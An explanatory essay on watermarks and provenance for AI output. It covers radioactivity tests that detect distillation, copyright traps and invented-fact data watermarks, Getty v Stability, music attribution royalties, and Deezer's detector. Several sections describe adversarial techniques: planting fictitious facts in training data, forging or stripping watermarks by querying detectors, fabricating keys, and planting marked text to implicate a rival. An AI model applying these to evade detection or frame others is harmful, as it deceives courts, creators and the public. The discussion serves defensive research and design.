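*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes two developers, Alice and Bob. Alice watermarks her chatbot's answers and suspects that Bob trained his model on them. Her watermark is simpler than SynthID-Text. The key and the two preceding words determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the software makes the chatbot more likely to choose green words.

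Bob's model does not learn the key. It picks up many small habits, such as writing "grey" a little too often after "cold and". Running the ordinary detector on whatever his model writes finds almost nothing, because most of its word choices follow words that Alice's marked text never covered. Alice has to look where the habits are likely to be:

1. She starts from a null hypothesis, which is that Bob's model never learned from her marked text. If that is true, her key has nothing to do with its word choices, and about 25 percent of its words will be green.
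2. She gives the model text like the text she thinks Bob used. If she has the model's weights, she feeds it marked text and records which word it would choose next at every position. If she can only chat with it, she asks it questions and scores the answers, counting only words that follow a word pair found in her own marked text.
3. She removes duplicates. Each combination of a word and the two before it counts once, and she ignores word pairs that already appeared in her prompt, because the model might simply be copying.
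4. She counts the green words and calculates a p-value, the probability of finding at least that many if the null hypothesis is true.

With *N* scored words, of which *G* are green, the p-value is:

*p* = P(at least *G* green words out of *N*, if each is green with probability 1/4)

Alice can detect a slight preference for green words because she can score so many words. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 when they had the weights. Out of that many, an innocent model would choose about 56,250 green words, give or take about 205. If Bob's model chose 57,130, or 25.4 percent, the p-value would be about 1 in 100,000. In a 200-word passage, nearly 40 percent of the words would have to be green for the same p-value.

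The third step protects Bob from a false accusation. When the researchers skipped it and tested innocent models through chat alone, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, which would have looked like overwhelming evidence against the models' developers.

### How much marked text Alice needs

In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had one of Meta's Llama 2 models write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all. They then trained an older Llama model on mixtures in which 0 to 100 percent of the pairs were watermarked. The result depended on the share of watermarked text, whether Alice had Bob's weights, and whether she had kept the answers he trained on.

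| What Alice has | Marked share of Bob's data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's weights and the answers he used | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Chat access and the answers he used | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bob's weights only | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Chat access only | About 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

Alice does not need to know exactly which answers Bob used. With access to his model's weights and 5 percent of his training data marked, the p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰ when Bob had trained on only a tenth of the answers she had stored.

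Bob can weaken the trace by training the contaminated model again on human-written text. When the researchers did this, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. The design of the watermark matters more. The researchers trained a model entirely on marked text and scored 30,000 tokens of its output. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the watermark depended on one preceding word, 10⁻¹⁰ when it depended on two, and about 0.04 when it depended on four. Longer sequences of words rarely recur, so the model has less chance to learn the pattern that follows them. Claude's watermark depends on the four preceding words, which suggests that its trace would be hard to detect with this version of the test.

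### Newer watermarks and a better test

The watermark in that experiment made the chatbot favour certain words. Companies now prefer distortion-free watermarks, which are radioactive too. *TextSeal* reports an experiment in which small "student" models learned mathematical reasoning from a larger model's marked answers. SynthID-Text, the Gumbel-max watermark and Meta's own TextSeal all carried over to the students, and the p-value for TextSeal reached about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The students' scores on school maths problems rose by 10 to 15 points, about as much as with unmarked answers. But the researchers had the student's weights and tested it on the same answers it had trained on, which are the easiest conditions for Alice.

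A Meta team that includes two of the 2024 researchers then tested the hardest conditions. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 small models on a larger model's watermarked solutions to maths problems, then tested whether they could detect this training from the small models' output alone. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the 2024 method detected 29 percent of the models when the watermark depended on one preceding word and 1.3 percent when it depended on three. Their own method detected 79 percent and 45 percent, respectively.

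The new method uses a small, clean model to measure text instead of counting green words. For any text, the tester calculates how that model's parameters would have to change to make the text more likely. The tester summarises the suspect model's answers, and fresh answers from the original model, as long lists of these changes. All maths answers push the parameters in similar directions, so the tester estimates those directions from 43 ordinary models and removes them. If the suspect model learned from marked text, the remaining changes should resemble those left for text marked with the real key.

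To find out whether the resemblance is more than luck, the tester also has the original model write answers under 999 decoy keys that it never used in public. The p-value comes from the rank of the real key:

*p* = (1 + number of decoys that match the suspect at least as well as the real key) / 1,000

Google's researchers use the same counting rule to set the false positive rate for pictures. If the suspect model was not trained on the marked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to rank first, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so.

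This method has limits that a rival could exploit, so a low score does not show that a model was trained without marked data. The method did no better than chance when 10 percent or less of the training data was marked, and its detection rate exceeded 90 percent (at a false positive rate of 1 percent) only when at least three quarters was. It also works only if the tester asks about the right subject. With a watermark that depended on three words, it detected 45 percent of models when the test questions came from the same maths collection as the training data, 9 percent with another collection of competition problems, 1 percent with school problems and none with questions about code.

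Continued training on clean examples of general reasoning reduced detection to chance and slightly improved the models' maths, so a rival could do this without making its model worse. A test that used the original training answers still found the trace in the weights of 95 percent of the models. A company that publishes its model's weights is therefore much easier to catch than one that offers only a chatbot.

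### Anthropic's accusations

Distillation, training one model on another's output, is a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, placed the accusation in a years-long debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

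Anthropic cited IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not cite watermarks. Anthropic said that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted the company's public product plans. The text these accounts collected presumably carried no watermark, because Anthropic did not announce a watermark for Claude until August 2026. That announcement did not mention distillation.

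Anthropic's records of who asked the questions are good evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but they do not show that a particular model learned from those answers. Outsiders cannot check the records, because Anthropic's post describes the logs without publishing them. A radioactivity test would provide evidence that a model was trained on the answers. A company that has identified the suspicious accounts may have kept the answers it sent them, and Sander and colleagues found that having those answers makes the test far more powerful. All three accused companies have published the weights of some of their models, which would also help.

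Claude's current watermark might still fail to expose a similar campaign. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly wanted Claude's skill at coding, and code leaves few free word choices for the watermark to use. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and a grade contains almost no text to mark. For that case, *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) proposes making the grader's scores follow a secret code, which leaves a detectable pattern in how the student model presents its answers and solves problems. The pattern survived continued training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

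### Traps planted by authors

Authors have one advantage over Alice, because they know exactly which text to test for, but their disadvantage in scale is much bigger. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, which would be roughly 1 percent of the data in the 2024 experiment but only about one part in 75 million of a 10-trillion-token pretraining collection. To use the same watermark, the novelist would also have to let software choose some of her words.

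A copyright trap needs less text. Mapmakers used to add nonexistent streets to identify copies of their maps, and an author can similarly plant an invented sentence in a book. Suppose she writes 1,000 such sentences, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the rest private. As with decoy keys, a model that was not trained on the book has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the published sentence more predictable than all the others. The test requires the model's word probabilities, which chatbots do not normally reveal.

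Traps have performed only modestly in tests. In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues at Imperial College London put traps into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Medium-length traps went undetected even when each appeared 100 times. With longer traps and many more repetitions, the test ranked a trap the model had seen above one it hadn't about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This accuracy is useful to a publisher that can pool results from thousands of books, but it is weak evidence about a single novel. Developers can also easily spot and delete a passage that appears so many times.

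Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, criticise earlier marks for this reason, and add that later training can make a model forget them and that outsiders often have only chat access. They instead plant plausible passages about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented person with a birthplace and a profession. The passages look like ordinary writing, so they are hard to filter out. Models memorised them better when the passages were longer, made up more of the data and described the invention in more varied ways. An outsider could then check for the mark by asking the chatbot about the invented person.

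The invented facts this remedy relies on do no harm in a novel, but in a newspaper, an encyclopedia or a medical guide they are misinformation, and a chatbot that learns them may repeat them to people who never saw the original. Hiding the passages from human readers would avoid misinforming those readers directly, but would make the passages easier for a developer to filter out.

Pictures can carry a dataset watermark without misleading anyone. Chang and colleagues cite a 2020 method that adds an invisible pattern to a collection of images. The pattern left a detectable trace in a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, even when only 1 percent of the training images had it. A large photo agency might supply 1 percent of a specialised collection, but Dible's photographs would never make up that much of an image generator's training data.

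### Getty Images v Stability AI

The best-known mark to reappear in a model's output was the visible watermark, "Getty Images" or "iStock", that Getty Images prints across preview copies of its stock photographs. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew those words on the pictures they generated. Getty sued the generator's maker, Stability AI, in the High Court in London, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) on 4 November 2025.

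Getty won a small part of its case, on trade marks. According to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case*, the infringement covered only a handful of images that Getty's lawyers had generated with older versions of Stability AI's model. Two had a watermark identical to the iStock trade mark, and an image of a Japanese temple garden had one similar to Getty's. The judge said that "a mere 'splodge' or heavily distorted word" was unlikely to be enough. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that she found no infringement in two later versions because nobody had shown that people in the UK had generated watermarked images with them.

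The watermark did not help Getty win on copyright. The law firm Katten reports that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had too little evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty also withdrew its claim about the generated pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The judge made no finding on how many of Getty's pictures Stability had used. She rejected the remaining copyright claim, that Stability was liable for bringing an infringing article into the country, because the model did not store copies of the photographs.

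Getty has permission to appeal on that last point, but the judge refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

A legible "iStock" on a generated picture is easier for a judge to understand than a p-value. But the claim that succeeded against Stability was about its use of Getty's name, so a developer can avoid such a claim by preventing its model from drawing the watermark, and still train on the photographs. The case also offers little to photographers unless they have a registered trade mark and a mark repeated across a vast number of pictures.

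### What each side would have to prove

Developers and creators ask nearly the same question about a model, but they are in very different positions to answer it.

| | Developer who suspects distillation | Author or photographer who suspects copying |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | The developer, whose software marks every answer automatically | The creator or publisher, who must plant a mark before anyone copies the work |
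| Share of the suspect's data | Possibly most of the data for one skill | Usually a tiny fraction |
| Access to the suspect model | Weights if the rival publishes them, otherwise chat | The same, with less money and expertise for testing |
| What a positive test shows | The model learned from text with the developer's mark | The model learned from a copy of the marked work |
| What else a court would need | Evidence that the rival got the text by breaking the developer's terms | Evidence that the copying was unlawful, and of the harm it did |

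The last row is harder for a developer than it looks, because a rival can say that its crawler picked up the marked text from public web pages. Sander and colleagues give another innocent explanation, that people paid to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot to do it. Marked text on one narrow subject, in quantities that would be hard to find on the web, would weaken both explanations, as would account records like Anthropic's.

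An author who shows that her book was in the training data removes the first obstacle in many lawsuits, but the Anthropic book case depended on where the copies came from. A trap that appears in every copy of a novel would not show where the developer got its copy. An author could put one trap in the e-book that shops sell and a different one in a copy she finds on a pirate site, then test the model for each.

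A court would also have to interpret the p-value, which is not the probability that the developer is innocent. Suppose 10 of 100 models were trained on marked text, and a test catches 45 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 10 and 0.09 of the other 90. About 98 percent of flagged models were therefore trained on marked text, which makes a positive result strong evidence. A model that passes still has about a 6 percent chance of being one of the 10, compared with 10 percent before the test, so passing is a very weak defence.

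### Fabricated claims and a neutral registry

These figures assume that the accuser chose the key honestly. Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest model owner could withhold or falsify keys to claim that its watermark appears in somebody else's model. The simplest method is to keep trying keys until one fits. An accuser who tries 1,000 keys on a model without the watermark has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one with a p-value of 0.001 or lower. A dishonest author could do the same with trap sentences by picking one that the model already predicts well and claiming to have planted it years ago.

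An accuser with a genuine key can also be wrong about who did the copying. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a model can learn to write text carrying another model's watermark. Somebody could use such a model to plant watermarked text where a rival's crawler will find it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Hugging Face act as neutral arbiters that store verified watermark records and track ownership. Their proposal is for marks inside a model's weights, but it would work equally well for text watermarks and traps. The owner could deposit a dated hash of the key, which reveals nothing about the key. In a dispute, the owner would give the key to a court's expert, who would check that it matches the hash and that the deposit came before the suspect model's training.

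A registry would also have to reveal how many keys each owner had deposited. Otherwise an owner could register 1,000 keys, test them all and disclose only the one that matched. An AI company that uses one or two keys for all its text could easily comply with this rule. A publisher with a separate trap in every book would have thousands of entries, so the court would have to demand a much lower p-value for any one of them or require the publisher to test its whole catalogue together.

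## Tracing AI music back to the artists it learned from

A planted trap or a watermark can help show that a song was in a model's training data. To share an AI company's income among songwriters, someone also has to decide how much each song contributed to a particular output, which researchers call training data attribution. Much of the effort to pay people this way is in music, probably because collecting societies already divide income among thousands of rightsholders.

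### Resemblance and influence

The simpler approach is to search a catalogue for music that resembles the AI track. A neural network turns each recording into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that recordings that sound alike get similar lists. The software does the same with the AI track and ranks the catalogue by how close each recording's list is to the track's. CLEWS, one such system from Sony AI, works on 20-second excerpts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising*. Short excerpts are useful because an AI track may borrow only a few bars.

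Anyone with the recordings can run this search without access to the model. But resemblance doesn't show that the model learned from a song. Two blues songs can share a rhythm because most blues songs do, and the closest match may never have been in the training data. The ranking also depends on the network used. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) report in *ARIA* that each network picks up some aspects of music, such as rhythm, harmony or timbre, better than others.

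Influence estimates are based on how much worse the model would have been at predicting a given output if it had never trained on a particular artist's catalogue.

influence of a catalogue = loss without the catalogue − loss with it

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the output, so a positive difference means the catalogue helped the model predict it. An exact answer requires retraining the model without each catalogue in turn, which nobody can afford for a large commercial model, so researchers approximate it. Many methods calculate how the model's parameters would have to change to predict the output better, and give a high score to songs that would change the parameters in the same way during training.

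Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, a Sony AI paper, make the model forget the output instead:

1. They copy the model and train the copy to get worse at the generated item, while it keeps practising on its ordinary training data so that it doesn't forget everything else.
2. They stop when the copy handles the item almost as badly as an untrained model would.
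3. They measure how much worse the copy has become on every item in the training set. The items that suffered most count as the most influential.

The researchers tested the method on images, not music. For each of 20 generated pictures, they removed the 2 percent of training images that ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and had it generate the same pictures again. If the ranking is good, the pictures should change more than after random removals. On a scale where 0.5 means no difference from random removal and 1 means perfect separation, the method scored 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76 on three image collections. A similarity search scored 0.66, 0.65 and 0.72. Resemblance is therefore a rough guide to influence, and on one collection it was nearly as good as the method. Hardly any two methods agreed on more than 35 percent of the top-ranked items, which is more worrying for anyone hoping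 to be paid.

A court would look for copying of particular expression, such as a melody, rather than either number, because copyright does not protect style. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a court of first instance held that an AI music company infringed copyright where its model had memorised protected works and reproduced them in its output. The judgment is not final. A song can strongly influence an output that copies none of its protected expression. A song can also resemble an output but have a negative influence on it, meaning the model would have predicted the output better without training on that song.

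### Splitting €1,000 by influence scores

Suppose an AI song earns €1,000 for the owners of the 10,000 songs its model learned from, and software scores the influence of each one. The simplest formula is:

payment = €1,000 × the song's score ÷ the sum of all scores

Suppose also that only three of the songs had any influence, with true scores of 5, 3 and 2.

| Song | True score | Exact scores | Song C gets 2.5 instead of 2 | Tiny errors in every score |
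|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | €500 | €476 | €100 |
| B | 3 | €300 | €286 | €60 |
| C | 2 | €200 | €238 | €40 |
| The other 9,997 | 0 | €0 | €0 | €800 |

An error in one song's score changes what everyone receives, because the payments are shares. The last column shows a more serious case, in which every score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, one five-hundredth of song A's score. About half of the uninvolved songs get scores slightly above zero, and the software treats negative scores as zero because nobody can receive a negative royalty. The uninvolved songs' scores then average only 0.004, but across the catalogue they add up to about 40, four times the total for the three songs that were involved.

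Ignoring every score below 0.05 would solve the problem in this example, but it would also exclude real contributors if thousands of training songs each had a small influence on the output, which seems likely for a generic pop track.

Errors can also favour the same songs every time. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, discuss "global influence", in which a few training tracks rank near the top for almost any output, often because the model finds them unusual or hard to predict. If five such tracks each scored 1 in the example, they would take a third of every payment. The researchers split each score into three parts:

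score = global + group + specific

A track's attribution score for an output has three parts. The global part is the track's average score over all outputs. The group part is its average score over a cluster of similar outputs minus the global part, and the specific part is the remainder. A track that scores 4 on one output, and averages 3 overall and 3.5 in that output's cluster, has a global part of 3, a group part of 0.5 and a specific part of 0.5. The global and group parts were too large to ignore in four music models, with every attribution method the researchers tried.

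Whether to pay artists for the global part of a track's influence is a question of fairness, which measurement can't settle. An artist whose track shapes everything a model produces has arguably earned something, but the amount should not depend on which song a user generates. A training fee would therefore suit this part better than a royalty on each output.

### A test of accuracy

In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether such scores could set royalties. They trained an open audio generator further on 475 tracks by 22 artists, then repeated the training 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time, to measure the true influence of each artist's catalogue on 200 outputs. Two leading attribution methods ranked the artists almost at random, with an average correlation of about 0.05 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.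 For six of the artists, one method's scores tended to fall as the true influence rose.

One method's scores were also about 1,000 times larger than the other's. This would matter more in a contract that pays a set amount per point than in dividing a fixed sum, as in the example.

Zhang and colleagues also work out how a contract should respond to unreliable scores. They combine a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue that the scores attribute to a creator:

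royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

Informativeness is close to 1 when the scores track true influence and close to 0 when they are mostly noise. Risk aversion measures how much a creator prefers a steady income. For the median artist, the signal in the scores was about a twentieth as strong as the noise, so informativeness was 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or just under 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty rate would be about 2.4 percent, and nearly all the money would come as a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 artists was traceable enough for royalties to be the better deal. The researchers estimate that the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times stronger to close half of the gap between paying with no attribution and paying with perfect attribution.

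Larger catalogues were easier to trace, because removing them changed the model more. Payment by influence is therefore likely to work for a record label before it works for a single songwriter. One songwriter's contribution would presumably be even harder to find in a commercial model trained on millions of tracks.

### Recording what goes into each song

Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the Seoul company Neutune, avoid the estimate by logging every recording their generator, MixAudio, uses. The user gives it no text, only a reference recording for each instrumental part and, optionally, existing music for the new parts to fit. The logged reference recordings did shape the music. When the researchers replaced one with another, the output's similarity in timbre to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the old one fell from 0.92 to 0.64.

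They also looked for copied works that the log would miss. Their software flagged 59 of 994 generated parts, and listeners judged that one of them materially reproduced music whose owners the log did not name.

A log like this is a much sounder basis for payment than an influence score. But it credits only the recordings someone chose for one song, and leaves out all the others the model learned from. A service whose users only type a description has no reference recordings to log.

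### STIM's licence

STIM, a Swedish society that represents more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, has tried to pay them for both AI training and AI output. In September 2025 it launched what it calls the world's first collective AI licence for music. CISAC, the international body for such societies, reported in *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* that the first company to use the licence would be Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate covers and new songs. STIM deliberately limited the number of works it covered at first.

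STIM splits the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, which requires only a list of them, but divides the money from generated music by attribution. Under its *License for AI services*, an AI company must use an approved provider to determine which recordings and works influenced its output, and how much. STIM's preferred provider is Sureel, a start-up whose technology has to be part of the model's training. Sureel therefore cannot trace the output of models trained without its technology.

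STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and initially has licensees send in monthly analyses to evaluate the method. Where the attribution scores are unreliable, it divides the output money according to how the AI service used the works in training. STIM may need that fallback often, given what Zhang and colleagues found, although they tested academic methods and not Sureel's.

Since 1 June 2026, STIM (2026) has included a work in its AI licences only if the creator has approved that particular work. An AI company needs a new licence each time it retrains its model, so creators can in principle be paid again.

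STIM's licence requires a "neutral" attribution provider. On 10 June 2026, Warner Music Group, one of the major record companies, agreed to buy Sureel, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Sureel is to remain a standalone platform that serves the whole industry, but Warner's own music could compete for shares, and the example above shows that a slight bias in the scores can move a lot of money. Zhang and colleagues argue that someone other than the creators must oversee the scoring. An auditor or a second approved provider would help STIM meet its own standard of neutrality.

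### Sony, Warner and GEMA

Sony Group, which owns another major record company, has announced no attribution product. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs* relays a February 2026 Nikkei Asia report that Sony's technology works in two ways. If an AI developer cooperates, Sony connects to the developer's model. If not, the system compares the AI track with existing music. heise's *Sony technology identifies original songs in AI-generated music* gives "30 percent Beatles and 10 percent Queen" as an example of possible output. Without access to the model, those percentages could only describe resemblance, though readers would naturally take them as what each artist deserves.

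In an earlier Sony AI study, unlearning identified a known training track perfectly. Dividing the credit for a new song among thousands of tracks is harder, and Serrà and colleagues write that current methods are not reliable enough for real-world use.

In November 2025, Warner settled its lawsuits against the AI music generators Suno and Udio and licensed both of them. Udio planned a new platform for 2026. Music Business Worldwide's account of the deals gives no payment formula, so Warner artists can't tell from it whether payment depends on influence, streams or a flat share.

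In *Two components*, GEMA, Germany's collecting society, asks for 30 percent of an AI music provider's net income, with a minimum that depends on how much music the provider generates. It also asks for a share of what people earn by reusing that music elsewhere, at least equal to what human-made music would have brought in. The calculation doesn't depend on tracing songs, so a faulty tracing score cannot change what the AI company owes, though GEMA still has to divide the total among its members. STIM's public pages, by contrast, explain how it divides the money but not how much a licensee pays.

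### Deezer's detector

The streaming service Deezer uses forensic detection to judge whether AI generated the whole track, without needing a watermark, but it does not try to find out whose music the model learned from. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports for the company that by October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. The figure was nearly 30,000 in August 2025. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that will let users remove them from search results too.

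Listeners gain most directly, because few could filter out fully AI-generated music by ear. In a blind test for a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of people could not tell it from human-made music.

The detector also protects the money that human musicians share. Fully AI-generated tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams, but up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and Deezer pays no royalties on streams it finds were manipulated. If a service with this policy divided €1 million in proportion to streams and AI tracks got 2 percent of them, excluding the fraudulent streams would keep about €17,000 from the fraudsters. The remaining €3,000 or so would still go to whoever uploaded the AI tracks, because Deezer still pays royalties on genuine streams of AI music.

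Michigan Public (2025) described a report in which Deezer's researchers acknowledged that their detector recognised only certain generators and that people could get around it. Deezer says it has since made significant progress on detecting music from tools the detector was not trained on. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 human-made tracks, about 90 musicians' tracks would drop out of recommendations on a day with 90,000 human uploads.

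None of this credits anyone whose work an AI model learned from. Deezer distributes the money it saves to artists according to their streams, so a star whose music no model used gains far more than an obscure songwriter whose work was in every training set. Han, Panahi and Tatar describe how the folk musician Murphy Campbell found AI-generated covers of her performances on Spotify in January 2026. Somebody had made them from her YouTube videos and uploaded them under her name. A label like Deezer's would have shown listeners that the covers were AI-made, but it would not have identified the performances they were made from or led to any payment for their use.

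## How the choice of beneficiary changes the design

A photographer's signed record and an AI company's secret watermark both show where content came from, but their designers made nearly opposite choices about who adds the mark, who can read it and which errors they tolerate. Most of those choices depend on whom the mechanism has to help.

| Mechanism | What the mark records | Who adds it | Default or optional | Who can check | Errors tolerated | Main threat |
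|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials for creators | The file's history, plus a name if the creator wants one | Camera, editing program and creator | Optional | Anyone with the intact file | Missing records, but not wrong names | Stripping, and thieves who sign first |
| Watermarks in AI images | This company's AI made or edited the picture | AI company | Default | Anyone with an account | Missed pictures, but very few false positives | Removal and forgery |
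| Labels on social media | AI made or changed the post | Platform or uploader | Automatic when the platform finds a sign of AI | Everyone who sees the post | In practice, a great many missing labels | Uploaders who hide the use of AI |
| Marks required by European law | AI generated or altered the content | AI provider, plus a visible label from some users | Compulsory | The public, or only experts for text | "Low" error rates, with no figure | Deceptive deepfakes |
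| Watermarks in chatbot text | This company's model was probably involved | AI company | Default, but for OpenAI only in the EU | Approved organisations | Many misses and about 1 percent false positives | Rewording, and people who misread the result |
| Filtering of training data | The developer's own model wrote the text | AI developer | Default | The developer alone | Many of both kinds | Text from other companies' models |
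| Tests of a rival's model | The model learned from marked text | Developer or author | Chosen in advance | Whoever holds the key, and perhaps a court | Misses, but almost no false positives | Further training, and fabricated keys |
| Music attribution | Each work's share in a new song | A scoring company | A condition of the licence | Collecting society and AI company | None safely, because every error moves money | Noisy or biased scores |

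Conflicts arise when people use a mark built for one of these settings in another, such as when they accuse a student of using AI based on a detector designed only to clean a training set.

### Removal and forgery

A watermark that survives editing can also survive a change of meaning. Suppose Claude writes a 200-word answer explaining that a mushroom is poisonous, and somebody replaces "poisonous" with "edible" and posts it. Claude's watermark scores each word using the four words before it, so the change affects at most five of the 200 scores, and a detector would almost certainly still find the mark. The detection would be accurate, since Claude wrote nearly every word, but it seems to make Anthropic responsible for advice its model never gave.

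An altered answer that still carries the mark doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether AI was involved, or to a developer filtering training data. It becomes a problem when people use the mark to decide whom to blame or credit.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) compares the two guarantees that designers usually offer. Robustness means that an attacker who can collect marked text and consult the detector still cannot remove the mark with mild edits. Soundness guarantees only that someone with no access to the keys, or to any text that depends on them, cannot write something that the detector wrongly flags. Soundness therefore protects most people who write their own text, but it does not protect a company from forgery by an attacker who has collected thousands of its marked answers. It may also protect honest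 writers less as chatbots spread, because people who read a lot of marked text could pick up its wording.

Lin and colleagues add a guarantee called unforgeability. Together with robustness, it gives one rule for any text *z* that an attacker produces, with a negligible chance of exceptions:

the detector reports a mark on *z* ⇔ *z* is close to an answer that the attacker got from the marked model

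The rule requires both robustness, meaning that every close copy keeps its mark, and unforgeability, meaning that nothing else can carry the mark.

An ordinary digital signature breaks when anyone changes a single letter, and earlier watermarks based on signatures did not survive editing. Lin and colleagues instead sign a hash that software can use to tell whether two texts are close, and they hide the signature in the generated text. Their construction handles edits that replace text in place, but not the insertions and deletions that most editors also make.

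The altered mushroom advice still counts as marked under this rule because it is close to what Claude wrote. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single measure of closeness can determine who is responsible for an edited text. They therefore propose a detector that also recovers the passage the model originally generated, so Anthropic could show that its model had written "poisonous". A teacher could compare a student's essay with the AI text it started from and decide whether the student had used AI in a permitted way. But if the detection key were public, anyone could recover wording that a writer had chosen to replace.

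Unforgeability would also make it harder for a developer to test whether a rival has distilled its model. The radioactivity test works because a model trained on marked answers learns the watermark's patterns and reproduces them in new text. Unforgeability rules out new marked text from any efficient program, which should include such a model. Lin and colleagues list detecting distillation among the uses of their scheme, but the evidence would come from a rival's model repeating the original answers almost word for word. A company may need one watermark to protect itself from false blame and another to catch copyists.

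### Open and restricted detectors

An open detector lets attackers test their edits. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an influencer who edits an AI-written medical post until the detector finds no mark. A restricted detector prevents this, but the public then has to trust the company's report of every result. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) cites an attack that needs no detector and copies the pattern from a marked image onto a forged image.

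*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) argues that if an AI company publishes its detection method, people no longer have to trust it not to report watermarks that aren't there. The company could still secretly sell unmarked ghostwriting to favoured customers.

*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can run it but only the issuer can create content that passes. Camera signatures are publicly verifiable, but most text watermarks are not, because the same secret both embeds and detects the mark. *DHMark* combines a public test with a registry of issuers. By design, a positive result shows only that the text contains evidence the issuer authorised, and the rest of the document may have come from anywhere.

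Ko and Kim's PP-Mark does something similar for images. The generator derives the watermark pattern from the prompt, the random seed, the model, the image size and a secret key. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that a calculation was correct without seeing the secret that went into it. This prevents a dishonest company from inventing a pattern to fit somebody else's image.

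To keep the proof short, the software checks only 32 of 1,000 positions in the pattern, chosen in a way that the company can't predict. If the company cheated at a share *s* of the positions, its chance of passing is at most:

(1 − *s*)^32

Cheating at a tenth of the positions succeeds at most 3.4 percent of the time, and cheating at half of them succeeds about once in four billion attempts.

The proof applies only to the exact pixels, so it stops working when a website resizes the picture. Ko and Kim therefore offer two kinds of check. The quick one takes 0.72 seconds, checks only for the pattern and still works after ordinary alterations. The strict one also requires the proof, which they estimate would take about 17 seconds to produce. Google marks roughly half a billion items a day, and proving all of them would take about 98,000 machines running around the clock if each made one proof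 at a time. A news agency could feasibly produce proofs for the pictures it publishes, while everyone else relied on the quick check.

Text watermarks might allow a compromise between public and private detection. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), the provider embeds two watermarks with different keys, opens a public detector for one key and keeps the other private. A forger can adjust a text until the public detector reports a mark, but gets no feedback on the private key. When somebody disputes a result, the provider tests for both watermarks. In experiments on openly available models, this caught most forgeries that had passed the public detector, including those by attackers who adapted to the scheme. Access to the public detector made the mark only a little easier to remove. If these results hold for commercial chatbots, they weaken the security argument for keeping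 text detectors private, but not the concern that the public will misread the detectors.

Huang and colleagues address a different weakness of restricted access, which is that approved users can usually run the detector on any text. A compliance team meant to check a company's published reports could also check employees' drafts. Their scheme sorts each generated text by topic and issues keys that work only for some topics. A conference could then give the chair of its biology section a key that reveals nothing about marks in physics papers. The chair could still misuse the key within biology, and the scheme depends on software that assigns a text the same topic before and after small edits.

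### What repeated checks reveal about users

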